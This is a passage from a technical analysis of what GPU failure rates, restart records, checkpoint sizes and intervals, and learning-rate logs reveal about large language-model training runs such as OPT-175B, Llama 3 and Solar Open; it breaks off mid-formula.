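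The failure rate, r, is hard to estimate because it can differ widely even between similar clusters. Meta built RSC-1 and the smaller RSC-2 to the same design with the same kind of GPU, but RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and RSC-2 had 2.34. Meta also had to replace GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1. Kokolis and colleagues think the workloads may explain the gap, since RSC-1 trained large language models and RSC-2 mostly did vision research. A job on 16,384 GPUs would be expected to fail every 1.8 hours at RSC-1's rate and every 5.0 hours at RSC-2's. Llama 3's figure of 3.1 hours falls between them.

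The model's fit to smaller jobs is harder to judge. Kokolis and colleagues say it closely matches their observations on RSC-1 for jobs of 4 to 512 servers. However, they also report a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while the formula gives 29 hours with RSC-1's failure rate.

The table below puts the published figures on one scale. The rates for OPT, Llama 3, ByteDance and Solar Open are calculated from the counts, assuming eight GPUs per server and, for ByteDance, 30-day months. The row for Meta's later run comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

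| Record | GPUs | What the count includes | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | Hardware restarts, partly estimated | 13 to 15 |
| Solar Open | 480 B200 | Abnormal terminations | 7.1 |
| RSC-1 | About 16,000 A100 | Server and hardware failures in jobs over 128 GPUs | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 Hopper | Failures, without planned changes | 2.6 |
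| RSC-2 | About 8,000 A100 | Same as RSC-1 | 2.3 |
| Meta's later run | About 32,000 | Interruptions | 2.3 |
| ByteDance, dense | 9,600 Hopper | Failures, without planned changes | 1.4 |

The rates differ by a factor of about ten. The chip generation can't explain much of this, because the three A100 rows alone range from 2.3 to about 15. The two smallest jobs have the highest rates, possibly because a team with 500 or 1,000 GPUs can tolerate a high failure rate per server, while a team with 16,000 has to reduce it or the job will hardly make progress. If so, restart counts grow more slowly than cluster size, and estimates of cluster size based on them will tend to be too high for small clusters and too low for large ones.

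A single cluster's failure rate also changes over time. Kokolis and colleagues plot a 30-day average for RSC-1 that moves between about 2.5 and 17.5, presumably in failures per 1,000 servers per day, although they give the unit as failures per server per day. In late 2023 a driver bug was the main cause of failures until it was fixed, and in the summer of 2024 a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up again. Some increases came from better detection. When Meta added an automatic check for a problem nobody had been looking for, the recorded rate rose because the check found failures that had probably been happening already. A well-monitored cluster can therefore have a higher recorded failure rate than a badly monitored one.

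Failure rates can rise or fall over time. Meta's engineers steadily removed causes of failure. Faulty GPUs accounted for 35% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions and 7.4% of those in the later 32,000-GPU run, where memory faults had become the largest cause. At ByteDance, failures became more frequent late in the two runs. Wan and colleagues blame wear from prolonged training and bugs in a new feature for long texts.

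Failures are also concentrated on a few bad machines, contrary to the formula's assumption. On RSC-1, Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 servers that kept causing failures, which made up 1.2% of the cluster but affected 13% of daily jobs. Finding and removing such servers cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. In Solar Open's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of the times a server was kept out of a large job.

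An outsider who has both the failure count and the failure rate for a run can roughly estimate its compute budget. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions and give the rate as 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. Dividing the count by the rate gives about 295,000 server-days, or 57 million GPU-hours at eight GPUs per server. On 32,000 GPUs, that would take about 74 days. If each GPU ran at Llama 3's 400 TFLOP/s, the total would be around 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Llama 3's. The paper calls this a "recurring training job", so the total may cover more than one run.

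The same paper also reveals part of the recipe. It describes a case of silent data corruption, where a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. The team traced the fault to 32 neighbouring parameters "out of 2T total" in a single expert of one layer, so the model was a mixture of experts with about 2 trillion parameters. A developer that wanted to keep such details private would have to check its incident notes closely before handing them over.

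### Telling one kind of restart from another

A training job can restart because a server broke, the job froze, the training itself went wrong, or the team wanted to change something. Each cause leaves different traces, but a scheduler's table records few of them.

After a hardware failure, the job usually resumes from the latest checkpoint on a slightly different set of servers. The failure often produces an error code too. Code 79 from Nvidia's driver, for example, means the system has lost contact with a GPU. But error messages can mislead. Wan and colleagues looked at 62 crashes in one month among ByteDance's largest jobs, in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The users' code caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21.

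When a job hangs, as the one on Aurora did, network traffic between the servers stops and the job writes nothing to the runtime log until a time limit expires. At ByteDance, that limit was 30 or 60 minutes. Hangs made up 9.9% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded across 778,135 jobs in three months. An outsider with only the job trace would count the time lost to a hang as computing time.

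A rollback after a loss spike is visible in the step numbers. If a job stops at step 50,000, has a checkpoint from step 49,900 and resumes from step 48,000, someone chose to go back further than necessary. The servers often stay the same, while the learning rate or the data may change, as happened with OPT. K2's records of its rollbacks are unusually complete. Liu and colleagues let the run continue for a few steps after each of its two big spikes so that others could study the spikes, and they published the checkpoints from those steps separately, so an outsider can tell the abandoned steps from the ones that led to the final model.

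Faulty hardware, not just the recipe, can cause a sudden rise in the loss. Salpekar and colleagues had 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers and traced all of them to seven servers. Some investigations took several days. Without the engineers' conclusions, an outsider could easily have mistaken these incidents for signs of an unstable recipe.

Planned stops reveal the most about the recipe. Llama 3's 47 planned stops included configuration changes and dataset updates as well as routine work such as firmware upgrades, so their dates can mark changes to the recipe. Meta's published recipe has two increases in batch size, several changes to the data mix and a six-stage increase in context length, and some of these probably required a stop. But the recipe seems to require far fewer than 47 stops in 54 days, so most were probably for routine work. A stop's date becomes useful when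 something else changes at the same time, such as speed, memory use or time per step.

At ByteDance, code or data changes caused 17.3% of all incidents. Wan and colleagues show one job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because engineers kept improving it, and its speed rose as they did. After a change, the engineers sometimes went back several steps to check that the new code reproduced the old loss exactly, so repeated steps do not prove that anything went wrong.

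The number of planned changes may be at most a weak clue to the type of model, because the evidence comes from only two ByteDance runs. The dense model had 20 restarts for planned changes in three months, and the mixture of experts, with over 200 billion parameters, had 31 in one month. Wan and colleagues explain that mixtures of experts need more custom engineering than dense models, which other developers have already optimised well.

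### Which failures cost compute

A restart count gives the same weight to a crash after five seconds as to one after five days. Acme's failure table corrects for this by adding up the GPU time of the failed jobs. Infrastructure faults caused only 11% of failures but took 82% of that GPU time. Mistakes in users' scripts caused nearly three-quarters of failures but took only about 3% of the time, because a program with a typing error usually crashes within about a minute and often uses only a few GPUs.

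The link between GPUs in the same server failed 54 times, in jobs that used 800 GPUs on average. These jobs accounted for 30% of the GPU time of all failed jobs, more than for any other type of failure. Meta's research clusters had the same pattern, with hardware failures affecting 0.2% of jobs on RSC-1 but 18.7% of GPU running time. For an outsider estimating lost compute, the few large jobs that failed after running for hours therefore matter more than most of the rows in a job trace.

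The GPU time of a failed job can overstate how much compute was wasted. A job that ran for three days and saved a checkpoint ten minutes before it crashed lost only ten minutes of work, but the job trace would list it as three days of failure. Measuring the real loss requires a runtime log, which records the step at which each attempt began and ended. If one attempt ended at step 10,000 and the next began at 9,000, the team ran 1,000 steps twice.

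The Shanghai AI Laboratory extracted these figures for two of its early models, with 104 billion and 123 billion parameters. The first ran on software that was still in development and lost a good deal of progress each time it returned to a checkpoint. The second, trained about a month later, lost far less because the lab had made checkpoints more frequent and added a way to save the current state before stopping a job. The two models are similar in size and the lab had to restart both by hand, including at night, so engineering probably explains most of the difference. An outsider could use the same comparison to judge how experienced a team is, though this lab's results changed substantially in about a month.

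### Effective training time as evidence

Kokolis and colleagues also have a formula for the effect of failures on effective training time. For a long job that doesn't have to queue after each failure, it is

effective training time ≈ 1 − N × r × (u + t/2)

where u is the time needed to restart and t is the time between checkpoints, both in days. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys t/2 of work. As an example, they take a job on 16,000 GPUs with RSC-1's failure rate, an hour between checkpoints and a five-minute restart. It would have about 13 failures a day and lose 35 minutes to each, leaving an effective training time of about 70%. With a checkpoint every five minutes, it would be 93%.

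Llama 3's training run lost less than 10% of 1,296 hours to 466 interruptions, an average of less than 17 minutes each, including reloading and repeated work. Salpekar and colleagues report an effective training time of 95 to 97% for the 32,000-GPU run, which had about nine interruptions a day, so each took five to eight minutes. ByteDance's two runs reached effective training times of up to 97%. The computation done in OPT's run was equivalent to running at full speed for at most 61% of the time.

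These percentages are not strictly comparable. Kokolis and colleagues count time spent waiting in the queue as lost, but they ignore failures caused by users' own code. They also could not reliably measure how much work each job repeated, so they assumed checkpoint intervals and restart times to calculate their figures for real jobs. A developer's choice of definition could easily change the result by a few percentage points.

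A few percentage points hardly matter when estimating compute. Ignoring restarts would make an estimate for Llama 3 at most 11% too high, compared with 64 to 85% for OPT. In 2021, a developer could plausibly say that failures and restarts had used up 40% of its GPU-hours. The same claim would be unusual today from a team running 10,000 to 30,000 GPUs, and an inspector could reasonably ask to see records of the restarts.

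Failures may take up a large share of training time on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need ten minutes to recover, which leaves an effective training time of 44%. The 18-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 12,500 servers would fail about every 50 minutes, and effective training time would be 80%. A failure every 18 minutes requires a rate nearly three times as high, close to RSC-1's. Servers may fail more often in the larger job, or the two figures may count different things. An outsider estimating compute at this scale could therefore need to subtract anywhere from a fifth to more than half for failures.

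### What automatic recovery hides

The OPT team recorded its restarts because people had to handle them manually. Software now does most of this work, which changes what the records show.

ByteDance's system keeps a small pool of tested spare servers and swaps one in when another fails. To change code, it restarts the program without giving up the machines. In tests with up to 16,384 GPUs, this restart took about a minute, compared with 8 to 13 minutes for sending the job back through the scheduler. Such a restart may leave no new row in a job trace, but it could still show up in detailed telemetry as a short dip in activity.

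Planned changes are harder to spot because ByteDance deliberately combines them with failures. Urgent fixes go in immediately, but other changes wait for the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default. ByteDance's dense run failed every 14 hours on average, so most waiting changes would have gone in alongside a hardware failure. An outsider looking for recipe changes among the planned stops would miss these, and might see only that a server had been replaced. Wan and colleagues present this as a way to save time, and there is no reason to doubt them, but it would also work very well for a developer who wanted to hide recipe changes.

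Salpekar and colleagues avoid stopping the job at all. Their method trains 10 to 20 copies of the model side by side, each on thousands of GPUs and on different data. When a server fails, only its copy restarts and the others carry on. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised their estimate of effective training time from 44% to 80%. The records of such a run would contain few complete stops to count, but telemetry would show thousands of GPUs dropping out together, which would reveal the size of one copy. Steps with a missing copy also process less text, so multiplying the number of steps by the normal batch size would overstate the number of tokens.

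When Solar Open's software restarted a failed session, the gap was nearly always 10 or 11 minutes, because the operators had set a ten-minute delay. Manual restarts had a median gap of only two minutes, but the longest took 430 minutes, and long waits occurred at night and on weekends. An outsider could tell from start and end times alone which restarts were automatic, and perhaps when the engineers were asleep.

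Automatic recovery hides much of what restarts used to show in a job trace, but the information still exists. ByteDance's system stores every code change in a database so that engineers can trace and reproduce it, and it has to track errors and replaced servers to work. These records are probably more complete than the OPT logbook, which depended on tired people writing things down. They are also much more sensitive, because the history of code changes contains a good part of the recipe.

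## What checkpoint timing and size show

A large run normally writes its whole state to storage hundreds or thousands of times so that it can recover from failures. Each checkpoint is a very large file, and writing it causes a burst of storage traffic that monitoring software can record. An outsider can often work out the number of parameters from the size of the file. In theory, the time between checkpoints also depends on the size of the model, but in practice it is a poor guide to that size.

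### From file size to parameters

Developers usually train with two copies of the weights. The GPUs do most of their arithmetic on a 16-bit copy, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. The optimiser updates a 32-bit copy, known as the master weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. The master weights take 4 bytes per parameter, and Adam's two running averages take another 4 bytes each. A checkpoint that stores all of these takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 12 if it leaves out the 16-bit copy, which the program can recreate from the master weights. The rest of the checkpoint, such as the step count and the position in the data, adds very little.

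BLOOM is a good test because Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives two file sizes, 329 GB for the 16-bit weights alone and 2.3 TB for a full checkpoint. If those are binary gigabytes, of about 1.07 billion bytes each, the weights take 353 billion bytes. At 2 bytes per parameter, that gives 176.6 billion parameters, close to BLOOM's actual 176 billion. With decimal gigabytes, of a billion bytes each, the estimate would be 164.5 billion, about 7% too low. The full checkpoint is seven times as large as the weights file, as expected at 14 bytes per parameter instead of 2.

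File size also helps separate parameters from tokens, which a compute total alone can't do. For BLOOM, the GPU-hours and OPT's 35% utilisation gave a compute total 10% too high. Dividing that total by six times the parameter count gives about 400 billion tokens, compared with the actual 366 billion.

The main risk is assuming the wrong number of bytes per parameter. Some optimisers keep one average instead of two, and some store their averages in 16 or 8 bits. The table shows how many parameters a checkpoint of 1.2 trillion bytes would imply in each case.

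| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Parameters in 1.2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 600 billion |
| Master weights, two 8-bit averages | 6 | 200 billion |
| Master weights, one 32-bit or two 16-bit averages | 8 | 150 billion |
| Master weights, two 32-bit averages | 12 | 100 billion |
| The same with a 16-bit copy of the weights | 14 | 86 billion |

An outsider who knows only that the file is a full checkpoint could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two. Having a weights-only file from the same run helps a lot, as with BLOOM. Padding the file with meaningless data would hide the size, but encryption wouldn't, because an encrypted file is about as long as the original.

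### Measuring a checkpoint from storage traffic

An outsider may not need to see the checkpoint files to learn their timing and size. Lablup found 523 checkpoints in 55 days of telemetry from Solar Open's cluster by looking for moments when the servers' combined write rate exceeded 20 GB per second. GPU activity, normally above 99%, dipped at the same moments. Each server wrote an average of 20.55 GB per checkpoint, and Lablup gives the total per checkpoint as 1,295 GB.

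Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 102.6 billion parameters and its optimizer as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 1,295 GB checkpoint implies 108 billion parameters, which is 5% too high. Lablup seems to have multiplied the average per server by all 63 servers in the cluster, although the job ran on 60. Using 60 gives 1,233 GB and 103 billion parameters, almost exactly right. The close match may be partly luck, since Lablup's rounded figures for groups of servers add up to about 1,272 GB, or 106 billion parameters.

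Those groups also show why measuring only part of a cluster is risky. Training programs usually shard a checkpoint, meaning each server writes a different piece, and the pieces can differ in size. In Solar Open's case, 48 servers wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. Someone who measured one server and multiplied by 60 would estimate either 130 billion parameters or 10 billion, depending on the server.

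Checkpoint size is harder to infer from reads than from writes, because each server fetched training data as well as the checkpoint when a session started. Each loaded about 200 GB, or 12 TB across the job.

A mixture-of-experts checkpoint gives the model's total parameter count, not the smaller active count used in the compute formula. Solar Open has 12 billion active parameters.

### The best interval between checkpoints

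If a team saves too often, it wastes time on saving. If it saves too rarely, it loses more work at each failure. Let c be the time that training pauses for each save, t the time between saves and M the mean time to failure. Saving takes up a share c/t of the running time. A failure comes once every M on average and destroys about half an interval of work, so failures waste a share t/2M. The total loss is

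c/t + t/2M

To find the interval that minimises this, differentiate with respect to t and set the result to zero. That gives c/t² = 1/2M, so

t = √(2cM)

Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule, after papers from 1974 and 2006. It omits the time needed to restart, which doesn't depend on how often the team saves. The rule assumes that failures are much rarer than saves.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies the rule to a run like Llama 3 405B. At 12 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint is 4,860 GB. Meta's storage could sustain 2 TB per second, so a save would take 2.43 seconds. With a failure about every three hours, the best interval between saves is 231 seconds. The run would then lose 2.1% of its time, split evenly between saving and repeated work. This interval is Epoch AI's calculation, and Meta has not disclosed how often it saved.

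### Running the rule backwards

An outsider who knew the checkpoint interval could try to work backwards to the model's size. The save time is c = t²/(2M), where t is the interval and M is the mean time between failures. Multiplying the save time by the storage speed gives the checkpoint size, and dividing that by 12 bytes per parameter gives the number of parameters. For an interval of four minutes and a failure about every three hours, the save time is 2.6 seconds, the checkpoint is 5.2 TB and the model has 437 billion parameters.

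This estimate is circular, because Epoch AI started from 405 billion parameters to get the interval. The 8% error comes entirely from rounding 231 seconds up to four minutes. The calculation squares the interval, so a small percentage error in it roughly doubles, and an interval twice the optimum would quadruple the estimated parameter count. Storage speed and failure rate are also uncertain. Meta's storage had a peak speed of 7 TB per second, and using that instead of 2 TB per second would give 1.5 trillion parameters. Failure rates per server differ by a factor of about ten between published runs, and the estimate changes in proportion.

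Solar Open allows a fairer test, because Lablup measured the intervals and estimated the save times separately. Upstage trained the model on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 100,000. The mean time to failure was 56.2 hours. The table compares the save time that the rule implies with Lablup's estimate.

| Sequence length | Actual interval | Save time implied by the rule | Save time from telemetry |
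|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 133.5 minutes | 159 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 32K | 199 minutes | 352 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 100K | 81.5 minutes | 59 seconds | 30 seconds |

Even an outsider who knew everything else exactly would have estimated the model at almost nine times its actual size in the 4K phase, which covered most of the data. The estimate would have been eleven times the actual size in the 32K phase and twice the actual size in the 100K phase.

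The team had little reason to get closer to the optimum. In the 4K phase, it saved about a third as often as the rule recommends, which raised its losses from about 1.3% to 2.2% of running time, a difference most teams could easily ignore. But an outsider's estimate uses the square of the interval, so a threefold gap in the interval makes the estimate wrong by a factor of nine.

Some teams do follow the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula and says that the team used it to set a 48-minute checkpoint interval for Ling-1T, a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters. Each save took 30 seconds. With those figures, the rule implies one failure every 38 hours on the run's 2,016 GPUs, or 2.5 per 1,000 servers per day, well within the published range. However, saving for 30 seconds every 48 minutes takes 1.04% of the time, while the paper gives 0.82%, which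 would fit an interval of about an hour.

Even here, save time would have been a bad guide to the model's size. Saves originally took 269 seconds, and the team cut this to 30 by storing a description of the checkpoint's structure instead of rebuilding it every time. Almost nine-tenths of the original save time was therefore unrelated to the amount of data written. An estimate calibrated on the faster saves but applied to a slower one would have made the model seem nine times larger.

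### Why real intervals differ from the optimum

Many teams seem to save checkpoints after a round number of steps. Hugging Face says BLOOM's team saved every 100 steps, which took three hours. Upstage may have saved every 500. It reports 7,200 tokens per second, presumably for each GPU, and batches of 55 million tokens. At that speed, a step on 480 GPUs would take about 16 seconds, so the 133.5 minutes between checkpoints would be almost exactly 500 steps.

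If the 466 checkpoints in the 4K phase are 500 steps apart, the telemetry covers about 12.8 trillion tokens of training, less whatever the team repeated after failures. Someone who didn't know the batch size could still guess the 500-step interval and calculate the time per step. For BLOOM, this gives 108 seconds per step, or at most 94,000 steps in 117.5 days. Processing 366 billion tokens in that many steps requires an average batch of at least 3.9 million tokens.

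Changes in the checkpoint interval can also show when the recipe changed. Solar Open's interval rose when Upstage moved to 32K sequences, which Lablup attributes to longer steps, and fell when Upstage moved to 100K. An outsider with only the storage telemetry would see two clear breaks but not what caused them.

Asynchronous saving further weakens the link between interval and size. The GPUs copy their state into the servers' ordinary memory and go back to training, while another program writes the copy to storage. Only the pause in training counts as save time in the rule. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) defines save time this way, as the "exposed" time. A large checkpoint may take minutes to reach storage but hold up training for only a second or two.

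On its Acme cluster, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used asynchronous saving with models of 7 billion and 123 billion parameters. With checkpoints 30 minutes apart, this cut the training time lost to each save by a factor of 3.6 to 58.7. Under the Young-Daly rule, a 58.7-fold cut would make the best interval between checkpoints 7.7 times shorter. But a team may well keep a convenient 30 minutes, and then readers can infer almost nothing about the model from the interval. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), an account of DeepSeek's cluster, describes a similar system that typically saves every five minutes. Each server can write more than 10 GiB per second, so a save finishes within seconds.

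Very large jobs need fast saves. Kokolis and colleagues estimated that, unless the failure rate fell a lot, a job on about 12,000 GPUs of Meta's RSC-1 cluster could reach an effective training time of 90% only if each save paused training for no more than about ten seconds. If each save paused training for five minutes, the rule would put saves 38 minutes apart, and saving and repeated work would waste about a quarter of the time.

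Engineers can also keep most checkpoints in the memory of other servers instead of in storage. Epoch AI calculates that sending each GPU's 4 GB of state to four other GPUs would take 0.32 seconds on a fast network. With Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval between saves would then be 84 seconds. Storage records would show none of these saves, though detailed network telemetry might. A team would still need some checkpoints in storage in case a power cut or maintenance stopped the whole cluster, but their timing would depend on those rarer events rather than on ordinary server failures.

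The rule also changes if a team maximises the share of time the system is available instead of minimising lost work. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, recommends a formula that includes restart time when restarts are the main source of lost time. In Epoch AI's Llama example, with a five-minute restart, this formula lengthens the interval by only about 2%. For a job that fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to recover, as in Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, and a save that takes 2.43 seconds, it would give an interval 28% longer than the Young-Daly rule does. An outsider who used the simpler rule to estimate the model's size from that interval would then overestimate it by about 64%.

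### Checkpoints that developers keep

A team can delete a recovery checkpoint once a newer one is safely stored. Teams often have to delete old ones, because a Llama-sized run that saved every four minutes for 54 days would produce 94 petabytes of checkpoints, about two-fifths of the storage Meta had available for the run. Developers keep other checkpoints to evaluate the model as it develops or to start a new branch of training. These follow a different schedule, so an outsider who mixes the two kinds will get the wrong interval between saves.

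LLM360 published 140 intermediate checkpoints of K2, an average of one for every 10 billion tokens. They are spaced for studying how the model learned, not for recovering from failures. Developers can also branch from a retained checkpoint, as Marin did to redo its faulty final phase.

Storage use helps to separate the two kinds. Solar Open's 523 checkpoints would take up 645 to 677 TB, depending on the estimate of their size, and the cluster's storage use grew by about 510 TB over the same period. If little else in storage changed, the team kept at least three-quarters of the checkpoints, so most would have been available for research as well as recovery, whatever their intended purpose. A list of files with creation and deletion dates would show directly how many were kept.

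Sometimes retained checkpoints are merged to make the final model. The Ling team kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up, then took a weighted average of the parameters of several late checkpoints. The merged model contains the early updates in full, since every checkpoint includes them, but only part of the later ones. *Every Activation Boosted* proves that this is equivalent to giving later updates less weight, much as a falling learning rate would. Knowing which checkpoints the team merged, and with what weights, would therefore reveal an important part of the recipe.

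### Recovery with fewer checkpoints, or none

Several recent systems don't fit the assumption that a job saves its whole state at regular intervals and reloads it after every failure. *TierCheck* (2026) saves a full checkpoint every 50 steps and smaller ones, which record only what has changed, every five. The rule in its tests is to find the shortest interval that slows training by no more than 3.5%, regardless of the failure rate. To interpret checkpoint timing and size, an outsider would have to know which files were full checkpoints and which rule the team had followed.

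*LayerCheck* (2026) affects file size as well as timing. It is for post-training, the stages after the model has learned from general text, and it saves only selected layers each time. To recover, it combines the latest saved copy of each layer, even though the copies come from different steps. This reduced total checkpoint data by up to 22.6 times. At that reduction, an outsider who mistook an average save for a full checkpoint could conclude that a model with 100 billion parameters had fewer than 5 billion.

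*Leto* (2026) lets a job recover from some failures on the hardware that still works, without loading a checkpoint, so the job needs checkpoints only for the remaining, fatal failures. If it can recover from a share h of failures this way, the mean time between fatal ones is M/(1 − h), which replaces M in the rule. With h at 90%, the best interval would be about three times longer. An outsider who counted every failure would then overestimate the save time, and so the model's size, by a factor of ten.

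Epoch AI describes a way to recover from failures without checkpoints. In data parallelism, several groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model, so a replacement server can copy what it needs from a healthy group. This works only if the copies are complete. Many teams save memory by splitting the optimiser's state across all their GPUs, so when one fails, no other GPU has its part.

*All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes CheckFree, a recovery method that needs neither a stored checkpoint nor a full copy. When a job loses the layers in one pipeline stage, the program replaces them with a weighted average of the neighbouring stages and continues training. This only approximates the lost layers, and the method can't recover two neighbouring stages that fail together. The basic version also can't replace the first or last stage, but an extended version can by storing some extra data. A team that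 relied on such a method would leave no recovery interval to analyse. It would still have to save the weights it wanted to evaluate or release, and the size of those files would reveal the number of parameters.

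## What learning-rate changes show about the training recipe

A training program usually prints the learning rate next to the loss at every step. While the rate follows its schedule, an outsider can often use it to work out how long the developer meant the run to be. A departure from the schedule probably means that an engineer stepped in, usually because the loss was unstable. The OPT-175B run has many such departures because its engineers often changed the rate by hand.

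### OPT-175B, run by run

Meta gave a team of five engineers about 1,000 A100s for three months. They expected training on 300 billion tokens to take about 33 days without interruptions, which left roughly two months to settle the recipe. Susan Zhang described what happened in talks at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2022 and at Stanford in March 2023, and notes from the talks give the settings for each run. Such notes can contain errors. For example, *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), an unofficial record of the workshop, gives the plan as 300 million tokens instead of 300 billion.

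The team spent October 2021 on about ten false starts. Run 1 used settings from other language groups at Meta and did poorly. Run 2 raised the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1, so all the weights shrank slightly more at every step, and the loss stopped falling. Run 3 used settings closer to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same size, and introduced gradient clipping. The gradient lists how much each weight should move to reduce the loss. Clipping scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm, or overall size, exceeds a threshold, in this case 1.0.

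Around then the engineers found a bug in the code that divided the model among GPUs, and they did not fix it until run 6. The earlier runs were therefore poor evidence about weight decay or anything else. In run 10 the team doubled the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4 million. This made no clear difference, so they went back to 2 million.

Run 11, in early November, was the first serious attempt. Its maximum learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, five times GPT-3's, and training became unstable within a few hundred steps. Over the next ten restarts the team cut the rate to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and later to 6 × 10⁻⁵, and lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 and then 1.0. It also tried skipping every batch with a large gradient, and turning clipping off. The tenth restart replaced one of the model's basic functions with a simpler one that was less likely to produce very large numbers. After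 that the run kept going, but the engineers couldn't tell whether the model was learning.

In mid-November the OPT team gave up on run 11 and started again with run 12, copying GPT-3 and Nvidia's Megatron-LM code as closely as they could. This may explain why OPT's figure of 63 calendar days is a week longer than Zhang's figure of 56 days. Counting back 56 days from the end of the run gives a start around 12 November, so the longer figure may include run 11, which contributed nothing to the final model.

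Run 12 began with a maximum learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and a clipping threshold of 1.0. The table lists the main changes after that.

| Restart | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12.01 to 12.15 | Mostly none to the recipe | Lost GPUs, hung jobs, software errors |
| 12.16 | Clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.3 | Instability |
| 12.17 to 12.34 | Resets of the loss scale | Overflowing gradients, along with hardware faults |
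| 12.35 to 12.41 | Adam replaced by approximate, then real, SGD | Instability |
| 12.42 | Back to AdamW, maximum rate cut from 9.0 to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Instability, and to match GPT-3 |
| 12.44 | Cut to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Instability |
| 12.46 | Cut to 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Instability |
| 12.51 | Raised to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, then cut to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Reason for the rise unclear |
| 12.53 | Cut to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Instability |

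By the end of its 143,000 steps, the model's maximum learning rate was a quarter of the original. Zhang and colleagues describe these changes in the OPT paper and plot the actual learning rate. Their table of model settings lists only the original 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so someone who copied the recipe from it would start with a rate that the team had to abandon.

The failed switch to SGD is a useful warning about reading logs. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Adam instead uses a running average of the gradient, m, and divides it by a measure of how large that weight's gradients have been:

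update = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The engineers wanted to try SGD without restarting from scratch, so they set ε to 100. That made the denominator about 100 for every weight, and they multiplied the learning rate by 100 to compensate. They also meant to set β₁, which controls how much of its old value the running average m keeps, to zero, so that m would equal the current gradient. They later realised that they hadn't, so the six runs had not tested the version of SGD they intended.

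Run 12.41 used real SGD, but it had a weight-decay bug and its learning rate was probably too low. The notes therefore suggest that SGD was never properly tested. The paper says that SGD "plateaued quickly", which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about SGD.

### What the OPT changes disclose

An outsider who saw only the loss-scale resets could conclude that OPT used FP16. This 16-bit format can't represent very small numbers, so small gradients become zeros. To avoid this, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor, the loss scale, before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If a scaled gradient is too large for the format, the program lowers the factor. The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers and normally needs no loss scale. According to Teague, failing to use bfloat16 was an oversight.

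The number format also affects estimates of model size from a checkpoint. OPT kept its weights in FP16 and Adam's averages in 32 bits and, according to notes from the Stanford talk, had no 32-bit copy of the weights. A full checkpoint would then take 10 bytes per parameter. Dividing its size by the more usual 14 would give 125 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

Zhang and colleagues used measurements that a loss curve doesn't contain to decide how far to roll back, so their choice of checkpoint would look arbitrary from the curve alone. They noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the loss scale crashed to zero and the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply. They therefore picked restart points where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and where those outputs would shrink again afterwards.

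Most of run 12's starting settings came from GPT-3, and so did the target for the cut in run 12.42, which shows how little evidence the team had of its own at that scale. The peak learning rates in the OPT paper are further evidence of this. They fall from 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the model with 125 million parameters to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the one with 66 billion, then rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. Extending the downward trend would have given a rate below 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the team's cuts eventually brought the rate into that range.

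The abstract of Zhang's Stanford talk, which Fu (2023) sent to the seminar's mailing list in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, describes the experimentation as "rather haphazard" because there was too little computing time to test every choice. The team had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by arguing them out.

Zhang and colleagues tested their data on smaller models. They dropped parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, after finding that these parts made gradient spikes more likely in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also found that an earlier version of their data contained stray escape characters, and that the model was reducing its loss by learning to predict them.

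The logbook also contains commercial details, which a developer might regard as more sensitive than a clipping threshold. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes built around OPT, quotes an entry that puts the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour. If that covers all 1,024 GPUs, the price was about $2.44 per GPU-hour.

### Calculating the planned length of a run

OPT's planned schedule was a 2,000-step warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero, followed by a straight-line fall to 10% of the maximum at 300 billion tokens. Ignoring the warmup, the rate after x tokens is

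η = η_max × (1 − 0.9x/D)

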